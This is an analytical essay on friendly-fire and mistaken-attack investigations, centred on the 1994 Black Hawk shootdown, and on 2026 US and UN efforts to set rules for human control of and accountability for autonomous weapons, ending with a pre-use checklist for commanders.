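The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the shootdown as the failure of a series of human, procedural and technical safeguards. The main ones were the flight plan, the fighter search, the AWACS, IFF, the visual check and the officer who could stop an attack. If each of these six failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would fail together one time in a million.

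But the Army and the Air Force ran their flights largely separately, which weakened several defences at once. Suppose that on one day in 100 a shared condition like this raises each defence's chance of failing to one in two. All six would then fail together about once in 6,400 times, more than 150 times as often as if their failures were independent.

An investigator who uses Reason's model will look beyond the pilots to earlier decisions and recommend closing holes in the existing defenses or adding new layers of defense. Commanders began making such changes the day after the attack. They put the helicopters' flight times in the plan, required a spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV worked before it entered the zone, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades.

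These repairs were sensible, but the Swiss cheese model does not explain why the holes opened or why several opened together. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, classes it as a linear model, in which one failure leads to the next. That is a little harsh, since latent conditions can include almost anything an organisation does. But an investigator could describe every slice in the Black Hawk case without noticing that one cause, the separation of the two services, had weakened most of them.

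### Are some accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. The argument has six steps:

1. Every large system contains faults, because nobody can make all its parts, procedures and people perfect.
2. In a system with complex interactions, small faults can combine in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see.
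3. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other quickly and with little slack, so trouble spreads before people can work out what is happening.
4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later.
5. Reorganising it cannot remove this danger. Tight coupling calls for central control, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot, and one organisation cannot fully provide both.
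6. Extra safeguards do not remove the danger either, because they add parts that can interact in new ways.

Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it is built into the system, even if it is rare. He proposes simplifying the system, adding slack, or giving up a technology whose accidents would be unbearable.

The Black Hawk case fits the second step fairly well, because few people would have foreseen that a vague flight plan, a mountain range and a pair of fuel tanks would combine to make a friendly helicopter look Iraqi. It fits the third step badly, since the fighter pilots had plenty of time and rushed themselves. Perrow's model suggests restoring slack, for example by requiring a second pass before anyone fires at a slow aircraft that threatens nobody.

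Perrow's model can also make an accident look less foreseeable than it was. Six months before the attack, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The prediction in the fourth step is also hard to test, because a system with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year still has a 37 percent chance of going a century without one.

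The main reply to Perrow came from research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied US aircraft carriers, among other cases, and rejected Perrow's fifth step. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews also train constantly, check each other's work and study small failures before they grow. The researchers agreed with Perrow that faults are unavoidable, but thought people could usually catch them in time.

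This research shows that an organisation can combine central and local control. It is weaker evidence that other organisations can achieve the same results, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) adds that many of the operations they studied, such as flying outside combat, kept competing goals from compromising safety.

A good safety record can also mislead. Before the shootdown, the operation in Iraq had flown for over 1,000 days without a major accident. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only a risk above about 0.3 percent a day, which is equivalent to a major accident every 11 months on average.

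About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order from the Airborne Command Element to break off an interception. After this near miss, the director of air operations told the F-15 unit's representative that the Airborne Command Element's orders were final. An investigator who follows the high-reliability research would ask why this lesson did not reach the pilots involved in the shootdown, and would recommend more practice and closer supervision. The task force had already asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on its staff, but got one only after the shootdown.

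### How practice drifts from procedure

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, offered another explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000), which he called practical drift. Each unit's daily practice slowly departs from the written procedures that other units rely on.

The problem begins when planners write rules for the whole operation on the assumption that the units depend closely on each other. On most days they don't, so the rules seem cumbersome and each unit finds an easier way to work. This causes no trouble at first, and newcomers learn it as normal practice. When the units later do depend on each other, each expects the others to be following the written rules.

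The AWACS crews had drifted in this way. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to another when they entered it. The helicopters usually stayed near the border, so handing them over and back probably seemed a waste of effort, and crews stopped doing it. This worked until the helicopters flew to Irbil and the controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there.

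Snook also blames a broken console, which had separated the two controllers that day. Leveson and colleagues object that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. If they are right, a working console might not have helped, though it would still have made a casual remark about the helicopters more likely.

Drift, the gradual departure of practice from the rules, is easy to miss because nothing breaks. Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* argues that models built around failing parts describe it poorly. Finding drift requires watching several units at work and comparing what they do with the rules. Where the two differ, the rule has to be either enforced or rewritten.

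An investigator who looks only for drift may be too easy on individuals. Drift explains why the AWACS crew stayed silent better than it explains why the pilots fired. The pilots knew they were under orders to report an unknown aircraft. Several officials told GAO that F-15 pilots in the operation had discipline problems, and the task force's commander thought rivalry with F-16 pilots had added to their haste.

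### Asking who controlled what

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control in her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Investigators first name the hazard, which in this case was firing at a friendly aircraft. They then draw the chain of control from the senior commanders down to the pilots. At each level, they ask what the people there had to prevent, how they could prevent it, what they believed, and what information could have corrected those beliefs.

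| Who | What they had to do | What they wrongly believed | Why nothing corrected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | Identify a target before firing | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | The flight plan gave no times, and the AWACS did not warn them |
| AWACS controller | Know where the helicopters were | They were close to the border | Mountains blocked their signals, and nobody looked up the code word |
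| Airborne Command Element | Stop an improper attack | The pilots would ask before firing | They did not ask |
| Task force commander | Coordinate Army and Air Force flights | Every squadron received the helicopters' schedule | The commander flew with F-16 pilots, who did receive it |

The commander's mistake is the most instructive of these. The head of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedule because F-16s sometimes flew low, but the F-15 squadron had not. The commander saw the schedule at F-16 briefings and reasonably assumed that everyone had it. A formal audit would have exposed the difference, but the task force did not conduct one.

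Leveson and colleagues trace the problem to a 1991 reorganisation that removed the post linking the Army's helicopter headquarters with the air staff. Nobody created another link. The remedies are therefore to make someone clearly responsible for each danger and to ensure that commanders hear when practice changes.

STAMP is the most demanding method for investigators, and its results can be hard to use. It finds that almost everyone at every level exercised inadequate control, but it can't rank those failures. Investigators also already know what happened when they decide what each person should have prevented. Two teams could draw the chain of control differently and recommend different changes.

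The same fact can lead to four different repairs, as the helicopters' wrong IFF code shows.

| Model | Explanation of the wrong code | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Layered defences | The IFF layer had a hole | Check each aircraft's code before it enters the zone |
| Normal accidents | Having two codes created a needless way to go wrong | Use one code everywhere |
| Practical drift | Helicopter crews had long used the outside code without trouble | Compare crews' habits with the written order |
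| STAMP | Nobody made sure that Army crews knew the inside code | Assign that duty, and have the AWACS report wrong codes |

All four explanations may give the code too much weight. The president of the accident board concluded that the fighters got no Mode I reply because the code was wrong. A later Air Force analysis found that the F-15s should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever the code, at the settings the pilots said they had used for some of their queries. Nobody has established why they did not. Investigators therefore have to test the facts before they choose a repair, because they cannot use an error model to detect a wrong premise.

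### Decisions made before anyone used the system

Ding argues that explanations like these start too late because they focus on how armed forces use a system once they have it. Many dangerous choices come earlier, when officials write the requirements and contractors write the software. US military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which specification, design, coding and testing happen in that order. Users try the system near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

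Three problems in development and testing cause accidents. Users see confusing displays too late for developers to fix them. Developers do not learn how crews will really use the system. Even when testers find a danger, the programme may still field the system.

A Patriot failure in 1991 illustrates the second of these problems. A small timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours, the clock was wrong by a third of a second, and a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

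Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued in the mid-1970s for the climb-or-descent indicator that Admiral Crowe suggested after the Vincennes shootdown, but the company did not add it. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report and none to RCA. Serving officers usually staff investigation boards, and Ding thinks they avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

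In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls had confused the crew about which stations controlled the steering and each propeller. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. It later surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, which the designers could have learned years earlier by asking them.

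Ding's positive example is the software that planned flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its Air Force developers worked closely with users, and when the number of flights strained the program, they fixed it within 12 hours. This is thin evidence, as Ding partly acknowledges, because the operation lasted only 17 days and a planning error could divert an aircraft but not fire a missile.

The accident cases are also limited evidence against the waterfall method. If 95 percent of military software came from waterfall projects, three accidents picked at random would have an 86 percent chance of all involving such projects, even if the method made no difference. The detailed histories are more persuasive than the count because they show a warning and the point at which someone set it aside. Releasing software in quick steps can also be dangerous if testing does not keep up. In War on the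 Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025), two former Pentagon test directors warn against fielding software without rigorous testing.

When the symbol for the Black Hawk helicopters lost its track, an AWACS officer put an arrow on a colleague's screen to draw attention to it. The colleague did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. Ding does not discuss this case, but the argument suggests that an investigator should find out who chose that limit and whether any AWACS crew had a say in it.

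### Testing the verdict of "lost situational awareness"

Investigators often conclude by describing someone's state of mind, as when the Navy found that the captain of the Gettysburg had "low situational awareness". *A systemic perspective of situation awareness* cites a study of major airlines that attributed 88 percent of accidents involving human error to problems with situational awareness. Because the label fits so many of these accidents, it does little to distinguish one from another.

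Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned that blaming a mistaken attack on lost situational awareness can be circular. An investigator may say that an officer fired at a friendly jet because the officer had lost situational awareness, then cite the firing as evidence of that loss. Flach accepted the term as a description of a problem but not as its cause.

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader criticism, using complacency as their main example. They argued that such terms replace one label with another, cannot be proved wrong, and get applied to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to study what people do instead of guessing at their states of mind. In a later article, Dekker also criticized the reliance on hindsight, describing lost awareness as "the difference between what we know now, versus what the pilot knew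 then".

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, citing many experiments, that researchers can measure situational awareness separately from performance. According to De Winter (2014), in *Controversy about human factors constructs*, they thought such a concept should be judged by whether measuring it helps to predict anything, and that it was meaningless to ask whether the concept itself is false.

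The best-known way to measure situation awareness is a method Endsley developed in the 1980s. Researchers stop a simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the displays and question the operator. They might ask where the nearest aircraft is, whether it is climbing, and whether it will pass within ten miles. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. This avoids circular reasoning, because they score the operator's awareness before anyone knows how the exercise will end.

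The method interrupts the work by stopping the simulation, and its questions may teach operators what to watch. Bakdash and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the scores and performance, a finding that *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) disputes. The same article calls the 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked".

Defenders of situation awareness have a good answer to critics when it comes to experiments, where someone measures it, but a much weaker one for accident reports, because nobody measured the captain's awareness during the battle. An investigator can still use Endsley's three levels to sort errors, but should identify particular beliefs and the evidence for them instead of giving a general verdict of lost situation awareness. For example, Wickson believed that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The flight plan gave no times for any, and the AWACS crew did not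 mention them after two reports of an unknown contact. An investigator can check each of these statements and use it to identify a repair.

Investigators can also test whether other people would have made the same mistake. The accident board filmed an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk from various heights and distances, and concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings. A fuller test would give fresh crews the same information in a simulator, without telling them which case it was, and pause the simulation to question them. If seven out of ten crews made the same mistake, the share of all crews who would make it would probably be between 35 and 93 percent, and even 35 percent would make it hard to blame one unusual pilot.

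### Records and questions for an inquiry

Someone has to secure the records within hours, because crews reuse equipment, systems overwrite data and memories change. Wickson forgot to switch on the recorder for the cockpit display, so part of the Black Hawk inquiry relies only on testimony.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Radar, IFF and data-link recordings from every unit, with their clocks matched | What did each display show, and when? |
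| Radio and cockpit recordings | What did people say before they knew the result? |
| Modes, settings and software versions, with the inputs and advice of any decision aid | What had the machine been set to do, and what could its operator see? |
| Target files with the date and source of each entry | Who could have known that a fact was old, as at Minab? |
| Fault logs and notes from shift changes | Did the crew have reason to distrust its equipment? |
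| Written procedures, and observation of other crews doing the same job | Had normal practice drifted? |
| Complaints and reports of near misses | Who already knew about the danger, and what did they do? |
| Requirements, test results and users' objections | Did developers know of the weakness, as they did with Patriot? |

Before judging any decision, investigators should trace events in order from each person's point of view, using only what that person could see and hear at each moment. They can then ask what made the action seem sensible, who had the missing fact, and what kept it from reaching the person who needed it. At least one investigator should come from outside the service, understand software, and have the authority to demand the contractor's records.

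Witnesses also need a reason to be frank. On the day of the shootdown, the Air Force began a safety inquiry, which would have kept testimony confidential. The Secretary of Defense replaced it with an accident investigation, which allowed more to be made public but also gathered evidence for disciplinary cases. Wickson first reported a friendly Mode IV reply, then nine days later described it as a one-second anomaly. Leveson and colleagues cite the threat of prosecution as one reason to discount the pilots' explanations. Two separate inquiries could share the recordings but not the confidential interviews, although families would have to accept that some testimony stays secret.

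An inquiry should rank its recommendations and say how to test each one. A team that assessed the operation in Iraq in mid-1994 made more than 40 recommendations. A second team came in October 1995 and made 166 more. By 1997, GAO could report only that "a number" of them were in place.

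## Writing rules for human control and responsibility

An inquiry's recommendations protect the next crew only if somebody turns them into orders, regulations or law. In late 2026 the Pentagon, the US Congress and states negotiating at the UN in Geneva were all working on such rules for autonomous weapons, and none had finished. A commander who activates one of these weapons still works mainly under older rules.

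### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war apply to every weapon. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

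"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. A missile crew with ten seconds to decide is therefore required to do less checking than planners who have had a building on file for years.

Verification is harder with an autonomous weapon because the person who activates it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The commander has to verify a forecast that anything matching the weapon's target profile in a given area and period will be a lawful target. Suppose a loitering munition attacks any vehicle with a certain type of radar switched on. If a friendly unit nearby uses captured radars of that type, the forecast is false before launch. A commander who loses the link to the weapon also cannot carry out the duty to suspend an attack.

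### What the Pentagon asks of commanders

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

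The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the word "appropriate" has no clear definition. In 2018 US diplomats told other governments that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon but need not control it manually. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

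Some flexibility is reasonable, since a crew facing a cruise missile cannot deliberate as long as planners choosing a building to strike. But neither a commander nor an investigator reviewing a mistake can tell from the text how much judgment is enough.

The directive has much stricter rules for acquiring weapons than for using them. Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before anyone develops it, and senior officials review it again before fielding. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) finds no comparable guidance on when, where and how a commander should use one.

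The senior review exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Such defense is much of what Patriot and Aegis do. Maven, the planning software that Central Command used before the Minab strike, is not a weapon under the directive. Most of the documented mistakes therefore involved equipment that the review would not have covered.

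CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close part of this gap by treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. A wider definition would help only if reviewers also examined the data and how staff use the software, because a program can pass every test of its code and still recommend striking a school that the database lists as a barracks.

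In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline passed in early September. RTVI, a Russian-language outlet citing The Washington Post, reported that no new version had appeared by the end of the month. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 text was still in force in early December.

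The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and added a chapter on the future, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The chapter foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replacing systems in which a person initiates each action. Commanders would then hold a veto instead of giving consent. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* adds that the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human control. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The chapter on the future does not authorise any action today, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

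### The bill in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define human judgment in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not the use of AI in nuclear targeting.

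The repository may be the most useful of these for preventing misuse, because mistaken attacks often followed warnings that did not reach the people who needed them. Months before the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, Army helicopter pilots had complained about fighters locking onto them with radar. It is less clear how the requirement to be able to intervene applies to a drone that finishes its attack after losing its link. The drone cannot receive an abort command, so lawyers would have to decide whether a time limit set before launch is enough. The committee also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

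None of this was law as of mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House had passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212. The Senate had failed in July to open debate on the committee's version, and staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Even then, the Senate language would probably return in some form, because it largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee in the new Congress.

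The draft also proposes a command for robotic and autonomous systems that would develop doctrine and joint training, which might fill the gap Deveraux describes. The Pentagon wants to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, but support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### The talks in Geneva

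Governments that endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI promised to train personnel to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias. They also promised safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These aims are sensible, but the declaration is not binding and nobody inspects whether states meet them.

States have sought firmer rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out that the convention works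 by consensus, so any state can block a proposal.

The parties agreed that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one. In October, 163 states had supported such negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

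The experts' draft was already weaker by then. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that US and Russian delegates succeeded in removing a requirement that a person verify any AI-selected target before a strike, along with wording that systems should operate "predictably" and "reliably". According to RTVI, the changes took about 15 hours on the last day of a closed session in September.

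The conference therefore did not change what commanders must do. States that want strict rules could write a treaty outside the conference, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of a new one too.

### Five proposals for human control

The official texts leave open what good human control consists of. Researchers, officers and campaigners have proposed several answers.

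| Proposal | What a commander must do | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control of each attack | Approve each target with adequate knowledge of it and its surroundings, and be able to stop the attack | Attacks on targets that no person has judged |
| Control over the whole process | Use the weapon only as tested, check the plan and report problems to its developers | Errors that enter before the final decision |
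| Meaningful human command | State the purpose, acceptable risk and constraints, then monitor the result | Supervision too detailed to keep up with the machine |
| Army War College framework | Have trained staff, complete a planning checklist and answer for the outcome | Use by people with no training or guidance |
| Minimum decision time | Wait for a set period before approving an attack | Approval without real examination |

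The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Its strictest form would require a person to judge every target. This requirement suits planned strikes and slow battles, but it is impractical against a massed missile raid. It also gives little protection when the person approving an attack sees only the result of the machine's analysis.

Larry Lewis of CNA, a US research organisation, argued in *Redefining Human Control* (2018) that the debate focuses too narrowly on the final decision to attack. People had made that decision in many mistaken attacks. Lewis wanted human control throughout design, testing, planning and operation, so that people at one stage could catch errors made at another. The history of Patriot supports this, because testers knew that its software misclassified aircraft but nobody told the crews. But when responsibility is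 spread over hundreds of people, each may expect someone else to check.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object that "control" implies managing a robot's small actions, which becomes impossible as robots do more. They build on mission command, a philosophy with Prussian roots in which a leader sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. The commander would treat capable machines similarly.

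This describes well how a commander might direct 100 drones. But mission command works because a subordinate who sees that an order no longer fits the situation can depart from the order to serve its purpose. A sergeant sent to destroy a vehicle will usually stop on finding children beside it, even if the order did not mention children, whereas a drone will stop only if its designers foresaw that case and built a reliable way to recognise it. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this difficulty, since they judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

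Deveraux also rejects the focus on the last seconds and argues that people always control these weapons by designing them, assigning their missions, and choosing when and where to use them. The framework has four parts. The military would certify the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons. Commanders would gain authority to use the weapons by completing a lawful planning process with certified staff. They would work under restrictions on targets and situations, along with a checklist for each mission. After an unintended engagement, investigators would share what they learned with trainers and developers, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation mishaps.

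It is the most practical of the five, and the part on certification addresses a fault that reviewers found in Patriot units. Deveraux is less convincing in treating completed planning as sufficient judgment, because the Minab strike also followed a planning process. Staff who checked a target against an outdated database will still mark it as verified on a checklist, unless they must also record the date and source.

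A minimum decision time is the simplest rule to write and audit. It mainly limits how many targets reviewers can approve. If each approval takes at least ten minutes, five reviewers working eight hours can approve at most 240 targets a day, and a command that wants 1,000 needs 21 reviewers. The rule would prevent 20-second approvals, but it would not make reviewers look for new evidence, and spending longer on an outdated record would not show them what has changed since it was made.

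The rule would also need an exception for incoming missiles. The crews who shot down the Tornado in 2003 and the F/A-18 from the Truman in 2024 believed they were firing at incoming missiles, so the exception would have applied to both. A minimum time can improve planned strikes, but it offers very little in air defence, because a crew that mistook an aircraft for a missile would be exempt.

### Does a human decision prevent mistaken attacks?

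Campaigners and officials often assume that an attack is safer if a person has to approve it. This is true if the person has information that the machine lacks, has time to use it, and does use it. Each condition holds in some of the documented cases and fails in others.

| Premise | A case where it held | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The person has other information | In 1980, US officers compared a false missile warning with direct sensor data | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little except a symbol and a missing IFF reply |
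| There is time to use it | Crews watched the convoy in Uruzgan for hours | A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission to fire |
| The person uses it | The captain of the Sides judged that Flight 655 was no threat | An officer on the Vincennes had the airliner's height on a console and did not check it |

All three premises have to hold in the same case. If each held for 70 percent of a machine's errors, independently of the others, the person would stop only 34 percent of them. How often the third premise holds varies greatly with the people and the task. In the experiments on machine advice, students in a simulated cockpit followed wrong advice far more often than West Point cadets identifying aircraft did. A commander therefore has to measure how often a particular crew catches errors.

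Requiring approval also does nothing to prevent mistakes that start with people. The F-15 pilots over Iraq misidentified the Black Hawks by eye, and no machine had recommended the attack.

Requiring human approval can increase the number of mistakes if commanders rely on it to justify looser criteria, even though approval by itself can only remove attacks from a machine's list. Suppose that 1 percent of the targets a program recommends under strict criteria are wrong. A commander who wants more targets loosens the criteria until 5 percent are wrong, and expects reviewers to catch nine errors in ten. If they catch only four in ten, 3 percent of the recommended targets are wrong and still get approved, which is three times the share under strict criteria with no reviewer.

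The opposing view is that better automation would prevent more mistakes than a human check. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine could hold fire in doubtful cases because it does not need to protect itself, and that it does not act from fear or anger. Some evidence supports this view. The computer on the Vincennes correctly recorded the airliner climbing while frightened crew members reported a descent. Simple software that compared a target's coordinates with the sender's position could have blocked the bomb that hit the American command post near Kandahar in 2001. A system in US F-16s that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground has saved more than ten pilots.

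A machine can measure the height, the coordinates and the ground in these examples. But whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep depends on facts that sensors may not detect, and an enemy will try to make the signs they can measure misleading. Patriot's classification software started the sequence of events that killed the Tornado's crew.

Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that software mistakes fewer than one in 100,000 friendly aircraft for a missile, testers would need about 300,000 independent encounters without an error, in conditions like those the software would face in war.

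Automation deserves more trust when it can only block an attack than when it can start one. Software that checks a no-strike list or friendly positions can delay a justified shot, and people may die as a result, but it cannot choose a wrong target. A person should keep the power to approve attacks wherever the three premises hold, and commanders should stop counting that approval as a safeguard where the premises fail. Many supporters of human control also want a person to decide because they think someone should be answerable for a death.

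### When ignorance excuses a commander

Courts and superiors judge a commander by the situation as it appeared at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully destroying property in northern Norway. Rendulic had wrongly expected a Soviet advance, and the judges asked whether that belief was honest and reasonable given the information available to him.

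An honest mistake about a target usually rules out a war crime, because the commander did not intend to attack civilians. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is disputed, as the UN mission's finding on Minab shows. Military discipline covers more conduct, since US law punishes negligent dereliction of duty as well as deliberate neglect.

| What the commander knew | Invented example | Likely responsibility |
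|---|---|---|
| Knew of the danger | Was told that the ship was losing IFF replies, and treated silence as proof of an enemy | Disciplinary, and possibly criminal if the commander was reckless |
| Should have known | Did not read the fault log when taking over the watch, as orders required | Disciplinary, for negligence |
| Could have checked | Had no warning, but had an hour and access to a new image | Depends on whether the check was feasible |
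| Could not have known | Relied on software with a hidden fault that its maker had not reported | None for the commander, but perhaps for those who knew |

The hardest cases to judge are those in which a commander had no warning of an error but could have checked for one. One way to judge them is to compare the harm the check would probably prevent with the harm the delay might cause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an old building file is wrong, and 100 civilians would die if it is, so the expected loss is one life. Spending ten minutes checking a recent image, which finds 90 percent of such errors, would save 0.9 lives on average. Delaying a strike on a fixed building does almost no harm, so skipping the check is hard to defend. If the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city, more people might die because of the delay than the check would save.

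Commanders also cannot use ignorance as an excuse if they chose not to know, for example by leaving civilian-harm specialists out of planning or dismissing alerts about old data without reading them.

The doctrine of command responsibility covers crimes committed by subordinates. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders answer for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps. A machine cannot commit a crime, so a commander whose weapon kills civilians by mistake will usually answer for the decision to use it, not for what the weapon did.

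Superiors share responsibility when they create the conditions for a mistake, for example by demanding targets faster than staff can check them. But people are seldom punished for a mistake that many helped cause. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force court-martialled only one person, an officer on the AWACS, who was acquitted. People can also be unfairly blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

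Developers have strong legal protection in the United States. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a contractor is generally not liable for a design if the government approved it in reasonable detail, the equipment matched it, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that only it knew about. Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had worked on Aegis, but an appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because it arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

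A developer's power to prevent misuse is also shrinking. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for contracts that prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems that national security agencies rely on. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic had wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. A fair argument for the memorandum's restriction is that a private company should not be able to switch off an army's equipment during a battle. But if a government removes the developer's ability to stop a faulty system, it has a duty to act quickly when the developer reports a fault.

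Officials can divide responsibility more clearly before a weapon is in use. The developer can sign for the conditions in which the weapon worked in tests, the intelligence staff for the age and source of target data, and the superior for the time and people available. The commander then signs for the decision to use the weapon in a particular place, knowing which of those assurances are missing.

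### A checklist before use

The questions below draw on the Senate committee's requirements, Deveraux's framework, and the causes of failure listed in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. They apply to any autonomous or networked weapon, and someone should write down the answers.

1. What may the weapon attack, in what area and until what time? Did testers try it in conditions like these?
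2. Have the people who will authorise, operate and supervise it trained on this version of the software?
3. Who last confirmed what the target is, on what date, and from what source?
4. Which civilians or friendly forces could enter the area before the weapon stops?
5. Which sensors, links or programs have failed recently, and do the units that depend on them know?
6. What will the weapon do if the enemy jams it, feeds it false signals or shows it decoys?
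7. Who can stop it, by what means and up to what moment? What ends the attack if the link fails?
8. Will the records show what the weapon detected and why it chose the target? Who will receive a report of a near miss?

"We assume so" does not count as an answer. If a question remains unanswered, the commander can limit the weapon to a shorter time or a smaller area, choose another weapon, or wait. If none of these is possible, a superior should accept the specific risk by name and in writing before anyone activates the weapon.
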